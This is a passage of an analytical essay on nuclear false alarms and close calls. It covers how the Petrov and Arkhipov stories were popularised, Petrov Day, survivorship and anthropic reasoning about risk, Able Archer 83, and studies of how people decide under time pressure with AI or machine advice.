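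Petrov seems to have found the fame puzzling and sometimes irritating. Shuster (2017), who telephoned him for TIME in 2015, recalls that Petrov spat at the first mention of his heroism. In 2004 Petrov described his actions to Russian television as "simply doing my job".

### Arkhipov: from an angry speech to a sound bite

Mozgovoy's 1995 newspaper article about B-59 ran under the headline "In Case of Ambush—Use Nuclear Weapons". Arkhipov replied at the Moscow conference of October 1997, in his only known public statement on the subject, and died the next year. He confirmed the chase, but used the word "nuclear" only when quoting the headline. The National Security Archive believes he wanted to supply an official version. Mozgovoy's 2002 book, *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, included Orlov's recollections.

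Most people outside Russia first heard the story that October, when the Archive held a conference in Havana for the fortieth anniversary of the crisis. "The sound bite here is that a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," its director, Thomas Blanton, told reporters, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Later writers usually leave out "the sound bite here is." Peace News quotes him as calling it a "lesson" instead. He may have said both, but "sound bite" makes it clearer that he was simplifying.

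The story of the three-man vote also spread from Havana. Sullivan's Washington Post report, *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, attributed it to Orlov, which would make him a witness for the rule. But the attribution is a reporter's summary, and Orlov's own published account contains no vote. The International Herald Tribune ran Sullivan's report on its front page under the headline "One Word From Nuclear War".

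Blanton was more careful a few days later, when he answered readers' questions online. In Blanton (2002), *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, he says only that Arkhipov "calmed the captain down". He explains that the story came out so late because the Russian submariners had begun to talk only in the previous couple of years. He also thought a nuclear exchange had been much less likely in 1983 than in 1962, a difference to keep in mind when writers present the two men as a pair.

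His milder wording did not catch on. For the fiftieth anniversary, the American broadcaster PBS showed a re-enactment of the B-59 story that a New York Times reviewer called "overheated". National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* acknowledges in its text, but not in its headline, that the details are controversial.

### What campaigners wanted

Arms-control and peace groups used the stories to support different policies. The Association of World Citizens inscribed Petrov's 2006 trophy with a hope for the elimination of nuclear weapons. Forden and colleagues concluded more narrowly that the alarm was a reason for caution about the complex warning systems both countries still operated.

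The Boston Globe's *SOVIETS CLOSE TO USING A-BOMB IN 1962 CRISIS, FORUM* (2002) reported that many participants in Havana accused President Bush of ignoring history as he prepared to invade Iraq. Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked for Kennedy, contrasted Kennedy's choice of a quarantine with Bush's commitment to military action. After Petrov's death, the magazine Arms Control Today quoted a tweet in which the Democratic congressman Adam Schiff cited Petrov and called for "careful restraint" in times of nuclear tension.

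It is easy to draw a lesson about restraint from either man's story. The case against launch on warning needs more evidence, because it depends on what the leaders would have done with a false report. Practical Ethics' *Petrov Day*, a post on an Oxford University blog, states that launch on warning was official Soviet strategy, but Khromov's notes contradict this. Campaigners who want to change American policy would do better to cite the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, because those happened under the command system they want to reform and the documents are public.

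### Petrov Day

On 26 September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, published *9/26 is Petrov Day*, which proposed celebrating the anniversary of the alarm. Yudkowsky (2007) hoped that people who decide not to start nuclear wars would one day be as famous as Britney Spears. Two days later, *Petrov Day*, by the blogger Kimer (2007), repeated the post's best-known passage, in which Petrov decides that "he would prefer not to destroy the world".

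Petrov Day became popular among rationalists, an online community interested in clear reasoning and in risks to humanity's survival, and in the overlapping effective altruism movement. Members of a shared house in Boston wrote a ceremony for it. *Petrov Day is September 26* describes its purpose as making catastrophic risk "emotionally salient", through examples of people who handled such risks well and badly. Some participants also use the day to ask whether their own work makes a catastrophe more likely, and to stop that work if it does.

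The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, gave its first award to Arkhipov, whose daughter and grandson accepted it. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, called Arkhipov "arguably the most important person in modern history" (quoted in Gilbert, *The Last Saturday of October*). At the following year's ceremony in New York, former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon praised Petrov's "wise decisions" (Tegmark, 2018, *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*).

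*Petrov Day*, a page on the rationalists' main discussion site, LessWrong, describes the community's unusual tribute, a game played since 2019 in which users can take down the site's front page for 24 hours. The aim is for nobody to do it. In the first year the organisers sent launch codes to selected users, and none of them used one. In 2020 someone posing as an administrator told a user that he had to enter his code to keep the site up. The user entered it, and the front page went down.

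Later exercises changed the rules. In 2023 the organisers asked users to choose the most important virtue of Petrov Day, then looked at whether they would promote their choice unilaterally. The first notifications misspelled "Petrov" as "Petroy". The organisers considered recalling them but decided that working out whether a system was malfunctioning was a reasonable part of the game. In the latest exercise on the site's list, a 2024 scenario, some players were generals and others were warning officers who reported to them.

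Members have argued every year about what the day should mean, and the button version is easy to criticise. A player who leaves the button alone gives up nothing and does what everyone around him hopes he will do, whereas Petrov risked dismissing a real attack. Petrov also had evidence to weigh and a report to make, while the player usually has neither. The exception was the player in 2020, who received a false message that appeared to come from an authority, had little time, and needed to check it with somebody. The game was not designed to create this situation, but it was closer to a warning officer's problem than the button was. The 2024 scenario deliberately restored the task of reporting.

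### Disobedience, a button and one man

Popular versions differ from the evidence in three main ways. They present an officer's assessment as disobedience, give him a button to press instead of a report to make, and leave out most of the other people involved. The table shows how several accounts describe Petrov's choice.

| Year | Account | What Petrov did |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 (reprint) | Forden and colleagues | "Took no action" |
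| 2004 | Plaque from the Association of World Citizens | Kept calm instead of alerting headquarters |
| 2004 | CBS News | Did not begin a retaliatory attack |
| 2004 | Votintsev, quoted by the news site MosNews | Told all the command posts within a minute that the information was false |
| 2007 | Yudkowsky | Sent messages declaring a false alarm |
| 2017 | The technology site Gizmodo | Did not launch a retaliatory strike |

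The errors appeared early rather than building up gradually as people retold the story. Writers were describing Petrov as able to launch missiles by 2004, or by 1998 if CBS correctly summarised the Russian magazine article it cites. Yudkowsky's later version is closer to Petrov's testimony on this point, and writers have always had both versions to choose from.

Many people who admire Petrov claim that he disobeyed. The EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, says he "defied Soviet military protocol". *The Man Who Saved the World*, by the arms-control group NTI, says he acted "despite protocol and pressure". But Votintsev called his actions correct. Lebedev's *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized* (2004) says Petrov had himself written the directive for handling such alarms. If so, he would have known how much room it left for judgement.

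Lebedev's article for MosNews also contains the most vivid account of the button. She writes that Petrov had a red button labelled "START" in front of him and instructions to push it to launch a counter-attack. But she reports that he told his superiors the alarm was false, which would make little sense if the launch had been his decision. The label may come from a mistranslation. The Russian word *start* means "launch", and Petrov told the BBC that a red screen lit up with that word. This warning of an American launch could easily have been mistaken for the label on a launch button.

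The B-59 story changed in a similar way. Arkhipov calms Captain Savitsky down in Blanton's account but "blocked" him in the EA Forum's. In the Lawrence Journal-World's report, Arkhipov reminds Savitsky that the condition for firing, a ruptured hull, has not been met. No surviving testimony from the boat records this argument, but if Arkhipov made it, he was applying the orders rather than defying them.

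As retellings give the hero a larger role, they shrink or leave out the roles of other people. Douglas Mattern, president of the Association of World Citizens, wrote in *Forgotten Hero Honored* that Petrov was in charge of 200 men. Few retellings mention the operators who told him they had seen no missiles. The popular story of a vote on B-59 reduces Savitsky and the political officer to the men Arkhipov had to stop. Most versions also leave out Gary Slaughter, the American who signalled the apology.

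### Why the Americans of 1979 and 1980 are not famous

The American officers who handled the NORAD alarms did much the same job as Petrov, and their display showed far more missiles. Unlike him, they have no film or holiday in their honor. "Heroes and Hiccups", NTI's collection of true stories about nuclear risks, includes stories about Petrov, a bear and a nun, but none of its titles refers to the NORAD alarms.

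Timing is part of the reason. According to the National Security Archive, the November 1979 alarm leaked to the press quickly, and Pentagon briefers blamed a staff member's mistake with a tape. In June 1980 reporters could write about the 46-cent chip that had failed. Readers learned the cause of each alarm before anyone asked who had corrected the error. The more personal account that Gates published in 1996 centered on Brzezinski waiting by the telephone.

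The American assessments are also hard to tell as one person's story, because officers at several posts reached them together and the official praise named nobody. The officers were not reprimanded and did not end up in poverty, so someone like Schumacher had no reason to look for them.

Their nationality may also matter, because an enemy officer who spares the other side makes a better story for Western audiences. Gilbert calls Arkhipov "the greatest US hero of all time". But nationality alone doesn't explain their fame, since the Soviet officers who cancelled the false alarm of January 1978 are as obscure as the Americans. Petrov also had a general to vouch for him and lived long enough to give interviews, while Orlov and a conference helped make Arkhipov's story public.

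John Bordne's story about Okinawa has never become as famous as Petrov's, although it had a named hero, a living witness and an order to fire. Perhaps this is because other veterans contradicted Bordne almost at once, while nobody from Petrov's shift has publicly disputed his account.

### Is the simple version worth keeping?

Defenders of the simple story can argue that its purpose is to teach a norm. A *2025 Petrov day speech* (2025) complains that history celebrates people who win wars, while those who prevent them remain unknown. Armies reward action and obedience, and the Soviet army reprimanded Petrov. A future officer who has grown up hearing that doubting an alarm can be honourable may find it easier to report his doubts. That benefit doesn't depend on whether a war would have followed in 1983. Petrov couldn't know what his superiors would do with his report, so he had to treat it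 as if it mattered.

The objection to celebrating a hero is that it draws attention away from the faults in the system that made him necessary. Petrov told Lebedev that his superiors were uncomfortable praising him after investigators found "a lot of garbage" in Oko. Celebrating him without mentioning those faults shields the system's designers from criticism. It may also suggest that somebody sensible will always be on duty, which is a poor reason to delay adding a second viewing angle or a separate test computer.

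People can learn the wrong norm from the story that Petrov didn't press the button. An officer who thinks that was Petrov's achievement may conclude that he should dismiss every alarm. Petrov looked for other evidence and told his superiors what he thought, which is harder to dramatise but easier to teach.

Peace News published the popular version of Arkhipov's story in 2012 and a corrected version, drawing on Plokhy's book, in 2021. The new article was more exciting than the old one, with a stuck signals officer, an American apology and a captain who changed his mind. It still ended with Blanton's line about saving the world.

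## Counterfactuals and survivorship bias in the record of close calls

To say that Petrov or Arkhipov averted a nuclear war is to make a claim about events that never happened. It is true only if three things would have gone wrong without him:

- Somebody else in his position would have taken the step he withheld, such as reporting an attack or firing a torpedo.
- Nobody further along would have stopped it.
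- One side would then have launched its missiles.

The chance that he averted a war is the product of the three, as with the steps from B-59's torpedo to a global war. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Reader's outlook | A replacement takes the step | Nobody later stops it | A launch follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Worried | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3% |
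| Alarmed | 80% | 50% | 60% | 24% |

Even a reader alarmed by these incidents should think that the world would probably have survived without the person who refused. The refusal can still be important when the chance of war was small. If a war would have killed 100 million people, removing a 3 percent chance of it saves three million lives on average.

Popular accounts pay least attention to what someone else would have done in the same position. Petrov thought his colleagues would have reported an attack, but apparently nobody asked them. Replacing any one American officer in November 1979 would almost certainly not have changed the outcome, because officers at other posts had noticed the same discrepancies.

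Multiplying average probabilities can understate the risk of a launch, because fear would raise several of the probabilities together. Suppose the Soviet leadership was equally likely to be calm or badly frightened. In the calm case, later posts miss the error 2 percent of the time, and when they do, leaders launch 2 percent of the time. In the frightened case, both figures are 50 percent. Averaging each figure across the two cases and then multiplying gives a launch probability of about 7 percent. Calculating the probability for each case and then averaging gives 12.5 percent, nearly all of it from the frightened case.

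The product also leaves out the route to war that reporters asked about in June 1980, in which one side's alert after a false alarm provokes the other.

### What the record leaves out

Any estimate of these chances has to start from the known cases, which are a biased sample. If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear exchange, few archives, veterans or historians would have been left to study it. The surviving record therefore contains only alarms that ended without a launch, so the human safeguards appear to have worked every time.

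Hindsight distorts the record in another way, because people celebrate a refusal only after the alarm has proved false.

| | The alarm was false | The attack was real |
|---|---|---|
| Officer dismissed the warning | Petrov in 1983; NORAD in 1979 and 1980 | No nuclear case, but Pearl Harbor in 1941 |
| Officer accepted the warning | Soviet radar alarm of January 1978, which higher officers cancelled | No nuclear case |

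At Pearl Harbor, two radar operators reported a large formation of aircraft approaching Hawaii. The duty officer, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was expecting American bombers from California and told the operators not to worry, but the aircraft were Japanese. Like Petrov, Tyler relied on what he knew about the situation to explain away a signal.

Secrecy also limits which cases anyone can study. In a podcast from Columbia University Libraries (2022), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas said that historians depend heavily on declassified papers and interviews from the United States and Britain, and to a lesser extent France. He thinks the known cases probably understate the number and seriousness of close calls. Scholars took three decades to grasp how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis had been, even though it is the most studied nuclear crisis.

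He is almost certainly right about the number, since most nuclear-armed states have released very little. It is harder to judge how serious the hidden incidents were. Frightening incidents attract journalists and requests for documents, so the incidents that remain hidden in the United States may be less serious than the famous ones. That reasoning doesn't apply to a country where nobody can request the documents.

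### Errors that nobody stopped

The nuclear record has no case of people firing after mistaking something harmless for an attack. Three airliner shootdowns show how that can happen with other weapons.

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Kamchatka and Sakhalin, killing all 269 people aboard. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, reinvestigated in 1993 using Soviet recordings. It found that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was an American reconnaissance plane and had not done everything they could to identify it. On the recordings, one general suggests the aircraft might be civilian, but another, Anatoly Kornukov, dismisses the idea because the plane came in from the ocean over Kamchatka. The pilot, Gennady Osipovich, later told interviewers that he had seen two rows of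 windows and recognised a civilian type of aircraft, but hadn't told his controllers because they didn't ask.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the Airbus for a fighter diving to attack. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's own recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, and suggested that men under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate *Sides* nearby, had judged the aircraft harmless. By his own account, he didn't intervene partly because he supposed that the cruiser's captain, with more advanced equipment, knew something he didn't.

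Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for retaliation. Later that morning, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 as it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's official report attributes the shootdown to a launcher that its crew had moved and failed to realign, which made the airliner seem to be approaching from the wrong direction. According to the report, the operator tried to consult his command centre, but the message didn't get through, and he fired without the required approval. Canada and Ukraine rejected the report as inadequate. Canada's investigators found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated.

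In the first two cases, someone's doubts were correct but had little effect on the people who could fire. Over Tehran, the rules required the operator to get another person's consent, but the operator could fire without it. Many versions of the B-59 story are weak because they treat a rule requiring consent as if it physically prevented the crew from firing the torpedo without it.

These shootdowns can't be used to estimate a failure rate for nuclear officers. A pilot or a ship's captain could shoot down an airliner within minutes, while a land-based missile launch needed several command posts and the national leadership. The sample is also biased in the opposite direction from the nuclear one, because a shootdown leaves wreckage and deaths, while a crew that correctly holds its fire may leave only a log entry. Still, the cases are evidence against any claim that trained people under pressure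 will reliably recognize a false alarm.

### What ten survivals can prove

Suppose there have been ten serious nuclear alarms, each with the same independent chance, p, of ending in a launch. The chance that none of them ends in a launch is (1 − p)^10.

| Chance of launch per alarm | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it implies that what happened had less than a 5 percent chance. By that standard, ten alarms without a launch rule out a launch chance above about 26 percent per alarm, since (1 − 0.26)^10 is about 0.05. They don't rule out a 10 percent chance, because the world would then get through all ten alarms more than a third of the time. Getting the limit below 1 percent would take 299 alarms without a launch.

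The 26 percent is an upper limit, and ten survivals are also compatible with a chance near zero. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examines a similar argument about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Some physicists were reassured that the Moon has survived natural collisions for billions of years. Kent points out that such survival can be read as ruling out only the risks that would have made it unlikely.

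Intuitive guesses about individual incidents can conflict with the overall record. A discussion called *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes someone who would have put the chance of war at perhaps 25 percent for many of the near misses. As the incidents added up, she began to doubt her ability to estimate such probabilities. She had reason to, because if each incident had a 25 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in ten of them would be less than 6 percent.

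The result also depends on what counts as an alarm. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in the eighteen months to June 1980. Treating each as a trial lowers the limit to about 2 percent per alarm, but it doesn't lengthen the period without nuclear war. There were almost a hundred such alarms a year, so a 2 percent risk from each would still mean a very high annual risk.

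Counting years avoids this problem. The 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a constant risk above about 3.8 percent a year. With a constant risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of going that long without a war would be 46 percent. The actual risk has varied, since October 1962 was more dangerous than most months.

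Alarms are not independent. If the same cautious habit explained every good outcome, ten alarms would be closer to one trial counted ten times, and one trial without a launch rules out only a launch chance above 95 percent. Governments also changed their equipment after several alarms, so later alarms happened under different conditions.

A better method would consider how severe each incident was, as well as the fact that no launch occurred. Hellman, an engineer who applies the methods of industrial risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, notes that crises vary in severity, whereas a cooling pump either works or fails. Ten alarms that officers dismissed within a minute would be much more reassuring than ten that reached a president. By that measure, if most of the witnesses are right, B-59 came closer to nuclear use than the American alarms of June 1980.

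### The anthropic shadow

Some people argue that survival is no evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed anything else. Their argument builds on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). *Anthropic Shadow* lists nuclear war among the threats to human existence but deals mainly with natural hazards such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions. If an eruption had killed all our ancestors, nobody would be here to find the ash. The paper calls this range of unobservable disasters the anthropic shadow and argues that it makes people underestimate risk.

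Their simplest model has a catastrophe with probability P, which humanity survives with probability Q. Among histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of a catastrophe, P, is 1/2 and the chance that humanity survives it, Q, is 1/10, survivors have a 1/11 chance of finding such a catastrophe in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that history can give no confidence about events certain to kill everyone.

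Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors on a dangerous planet would find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But there would be very few such survivors, so anyone who finds a long history with few catastrophes probably lives on a safe planet. He shows that these two effects cancel out, so given enough history, the observed rate is a good guide to the true one.

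In an invented example, 100,000 dangerous planets each have a 1/2 chance of a catastrophe in each period, and 100,000 safer planets each have a 1/11 chance. Every catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone on the planet. After ten periods, about 250 dangerous planets and 42,600 safer ones still have inhabitants. Among the inhabited planets with exactly one past catastrophe, about 98 are dangerous and 3,855 are safer. People who find one catastrophe in ten periods can therefore be fairly confident that the risk is close to 1/11, as a simple count would suggest.

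Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth and would have survived if it had been destroyed. The Martian and an Earthling can know all the same facts about the Earth's history. If the Martian may treat the Earth's survival as a sign of low risk, Thomas sees no reason why the Earthling may not. He admits that part of his argument, on how people should reason about which observer they are, will remain controversial.

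*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the same reasoning to the Cold War. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that a cold war has a 99 percent chance of causing extinction or that it has a 10 percent chance. The chance of survival is 1 percent under the first and 90 percent under the second, so survivors should favour the second by 90 to 1. Two rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence give the same answer.

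The 90 to 1 ratio comes from comparing a hypothesis in which war was nearly certain with one in which survival was fairly likely. If the two chances of war were instead 50 percent and 5 percent, survival would favour the lower figure by less than 2 to 1. Survival is only weak evidence when both hypotheses made it reasonably likely.

The anthropic shadow would also be weak for nuclear war, because many people would probably survive. With P at 1/2 and Q at 1/2, Ćirković's ratio falls from 5.5 to 1.5. Michael Vassar makes a related point, reported in the same article, that if nuclear wars were common and people usually rebuilt afterwards, most observers would find a nuclear war in their past. Nobody has found one on that scale. The small number of serious alarms, and doubt about how serious each one was, limit what the record can show far more than the anthropic shadow does.

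### Luck, prudence and hindsight

Pelopidas believes that luck played a large part in the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis. *Retrospective Illusions?*, the Wilson Center's summary of his talk on the crisis, lists leaders' false or missing information and the limits of weapon safety as evidence. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that confidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous because it stops them from learning from past crises. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) extends this criticism to researchers, whose work he thinks suffers from a bias towards survival.

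He also contributed, with Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams and Sasan Aghlani, to *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study of 13 cases published by the London think tank Chatham House. It concludes that individuals' judgement prevented disaster on several occasions, often against protocol. The evidence for disobedience is weak in the best-known cases, but the main conclusion doesn't require it, because a system can depend too heavily on people's judgement even when they follow its rules.

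Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, takes the opposite view. He reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that the people in charge were nearly always careful and that most events did not come very close to nuclear use.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as luck. A careful officer's decision is prudence, but for everyone else it is luck that he was on duty. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the outcome would have been the same with different people in place. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 support Tertrais, since officers at several posts independently reached the same view. B-59 supports Pelopidas, particularly if a man stuck on a stairway gave Arkhipov the time he needed. The 1983 alarm could support either, depending on whether the Soviet posts above Petrov would have caught an error.

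The psychologist Philip Tetlock found reasons to distrust expert judgments about close calls. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he asked specialists how easily history could have turned out differently. They tended to accept a close call when it rescued their own theory or forecast and to reject one when it threatened that theory or forecast. An expert who believes that deterrence is stable will therefore tend to conclude that the crises didn't come very close to nuclear war, which then seems to confirm the belief.

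Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts who considered the possible violent endings of the missile crisis one at a time judged violence more likely than those who considered it as a single possibility. A list of everything that nearly went wrong can therefore make war look more probable than it was. Breaking one route to war into a chain of necessary steps, as the table of three chances at the start of this section does, may have the opposite effect, since each added step lowers the product of the probabilities.

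### Able Archer 83

NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise is a good test of these arguments because experts disagree about how dangerous it was, and the officer at its centre later doubted his decision.

A British intelligence report of March 1984 describes Able Archer 83 as an annual exercise, held from 2 to 11 November 1983, in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had begun with forces already at General Alert, but this one included messages simulating their move from normal readiness to General Alert. These changes might have made the exercise look more like real preparation to Soviet officers intercepting the messages.

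The Soviet Union responded with its own alert. A memo by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, which the State Department published in 2021, reports that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In 1983 Perroots was the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Forces in Europe. When his commander asked whether to raise the American alert level, he advised against it because he saw too little evidence to justify it.

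He declined to escalate in response to a real Soviet alert, not a false alarm, but he couldn't tell whether the alert was defensive or how far it went. In the memo, written as he retired in January 1989, he admitted that he wasn't sure what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned later. His advice may well have been right, but he gave it partly because he lacked information, which is close to what Pelopidas means by luck.

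The evidence that he averted something is unusually strong for the first of the three conditions. In a reply to the memo, which the State Department also published, two senior CIA officials warned that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences". His commander had already raised the possibility of an alert. The later steps are much less certain. Soviet officers would have had to notice the American alert and take it for preparation to attack, and their leaders would have had to decide to strike first. If the Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, it would not have prevented a Soviet first strike. A CIA study of Warsaw Pact writings describes Soviet doctrine as strongly biased towards striking first once NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons.

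Perroots's memo led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to investigate. Its 94-page report of 1990 drew on more than 75 interviews. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and it thought at least some of their forces had prepared to preempt or counter a NATO strike. It commended Perroots for avoiding escalation and concluded that American intelligence had told the President the risks were lower than they were.

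Other evidence points the other way. The CIA study acknowledges uncertainty about how far the war scare reflected real fear and how far Soviet officials used it for their own ends. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Eastern bloc archives that Warsaw Pact intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise and that the leadership did not fear an imminent attack. A February 1984 article in a Soviet military journal described NATO's 1983 exercises as hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. That shows concern about exercises in general, but an officer who wanted more money for readiness would also have had reason to write it.

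The evidence that Soviet forces went on alert is stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders feared an attack. Soviet air units could prepare nuclear weapons as a precaution even if leaders in Moscow expected the exercise to end on schedule. The board's evidence suggests that an American counter-alert would have been dangerous, but it doesn't show that Soviet leaders were close to ordering a strike.

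Historians might never have learned of Perroots's part in the episode. The board's report became public only in 2015, after the National Security Archive had fought for it for 12 years, and until then outsiders didn't know that his memo existed. According to the Archive's *General Leonard H. Perroots, Who Deescalated Risk of Nuclear War* (2017), its researcher received a reply to a request for Perroots's letter about the episode on the day Perroots died. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which he had once directed, said it could not find its copy, explaining that its directorates had kept their own records and had often lost or destroyed them.

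After the memo appeared in the official history, the Archive sued the CIA for a copy of the original. A federal judge ruled that the CIA could withhold it because the agency had not been properly involved in the publication, and an appeals court agreed in 2024. Meanwhile, the whole volume had disappeared from the State Department's website for what officials called technical reasons. Reader Supported News' *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, reports that the volume returned in January 2025 without its 15 pages on Able Archer. A short note recorded the deletion but gave no reason.

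The Post reported the change that November. A State Department official told the newspaper that the courts had upheld withholding the information and that the department didn't have to give public notice. The Archive replied that the courts had not addressed removing text already in print, and it published its own copies of the missing pages on 14 November 2025.

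## Whether the lesson holds when machines advise or act in seconds

Computers already sorted the evidence in 1983, when Oko's program mistook five bright points for missiles and rated the alarm highly reliable. Petrov still had a few minutes, colleagues at other screens and a telephone. Newer software can recommend a response as well as report an attack, and some weapons and trading programs act before anyone could call to check.

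The officers' refusals depended on five conditions. The table sets each one against two newer arrangements.

| Condition | In the episodes | A person with an AI adviser | A system that acts in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to think | Petrov had perhaps ten | Remain, unless faster advice leads to shorter deadlines | Gone, unless designers build in a delay |
| A second source | Working satellites and radars that detected nothing | Remains only if the AI doesn't process both sources | The system has to make the comparison itself |
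| Knowledge of the system | Petrov had worked on Oko's software | Weaker if nobody can explain the output | Useful beforehand, when people choose the settings |
| Authority to say no | Officers could call an alarm false | Remains on paper, but people may not use it | People can only switch the system off, usually in advance |
| A safe default | Nothing launched while officers checked | Depends on how the options present waiting | Depends on whether the system holds fire when nobody responds |

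The Americans of November 1979 had all five. Petrov had no useful radar reading in his first minutes and partly made up for it with what he knew about Oko. But a safe default matters more than the others. An officer who is slow, badly informed or afraid of his superiors does little harm if nothing irreversible happens while people wait. But if the system fires unless somebody objects, he has to judge the alarm quickly and correctly, and his objection has to get through.

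### Fifteen minutes as president

Extra minutes help only if people use them to question the warning. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a peace institute in Hamburg, used a virtual-reality simulation to study what people do with the time. They called the simulation The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries an American president's launch codes.

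Participants put on a headset, play the US president and learn that warning systems show nuclear missiles on their way. They have 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a notice from Kütt's institute, IFSH. If they wait longer, the incoming missiles may destroy America's land-based ones. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports that the researchers ran their sessions between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington.

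Riles, who interviewed Weiner, reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision* that two-thirds of the participants launched nuclear weapons, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a Guardian article, quotes Kütt as saying earlier that "only very few decided not to respond". The third who did not launch are more than "very few", but Kütt was speaking while the work was still under way, and the two statements may describe different groups.

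Weiner told the Guardian that participants "wished they knew more" but felt pressure to decide anyway. In her interview with Riles, she said that people in a crisis fall back on learned habits and phrases, and try to protect missiles rather than lives. A seminar abstract from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations, and questions whether any president would decide as rationally as American policy assumes.

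The result is a warning against relying on time alone, but I wouldn't treat two-thirds as an estimate of what presidents would do. The participants were students and policy professionals who had not had a president's briefings and knew that nobody would die. Some may have launched to see what happened, and others may have held back because researchers were watching. The team also built the simulation with Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and has shown it to members of Congress. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, with release set for December 2025. They should make it easier to see how much thought participants gave to the possibility of a false alarm.

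A later survey by Weiner suggests the list of options may have caused some of the launches. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when not launching was a listed option. Without that option, some of them had picked the strike with the fewest deaths. A president can always decline, but Weiner concludes that these people lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option nobody had offered.

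Adding a strike to the list of options can make people more willing to use a nuclear weapon. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and their colleagues asked people whether they would use one to save American troops in a war with Iran. When the list offered two strikes, one killing 100,000 civilians and one killing two million, some people who would otherwise have declined chose the smaller one because it looked acceptable beside the larger.

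Software that drafts a leader's options could therefore steer the decision, even though a person would still formally make it. The software might leave out the option to wait, or place a limited strike beside a much worse one. Weiner wants every list to include not launching, with the same visual and audio support as the strikes. That rule would take almost nothing to adopt, and it would apply equally to briefings from generals and computers.

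### How readily people follow a machine

An officer advised by AI must also be willing to contradict it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how often people give up their own answer after hearing a machine's. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, a thousand each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, in which part or all of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and they could change theirs. The researchers varied three things at random:

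- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing
- whether its recommendation was correct

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of rounds. This understates how often they yielded to contrary advice, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with their first answer. If the advice contradicted them in half of the rounds, as random advice should on a question with two answers, they changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

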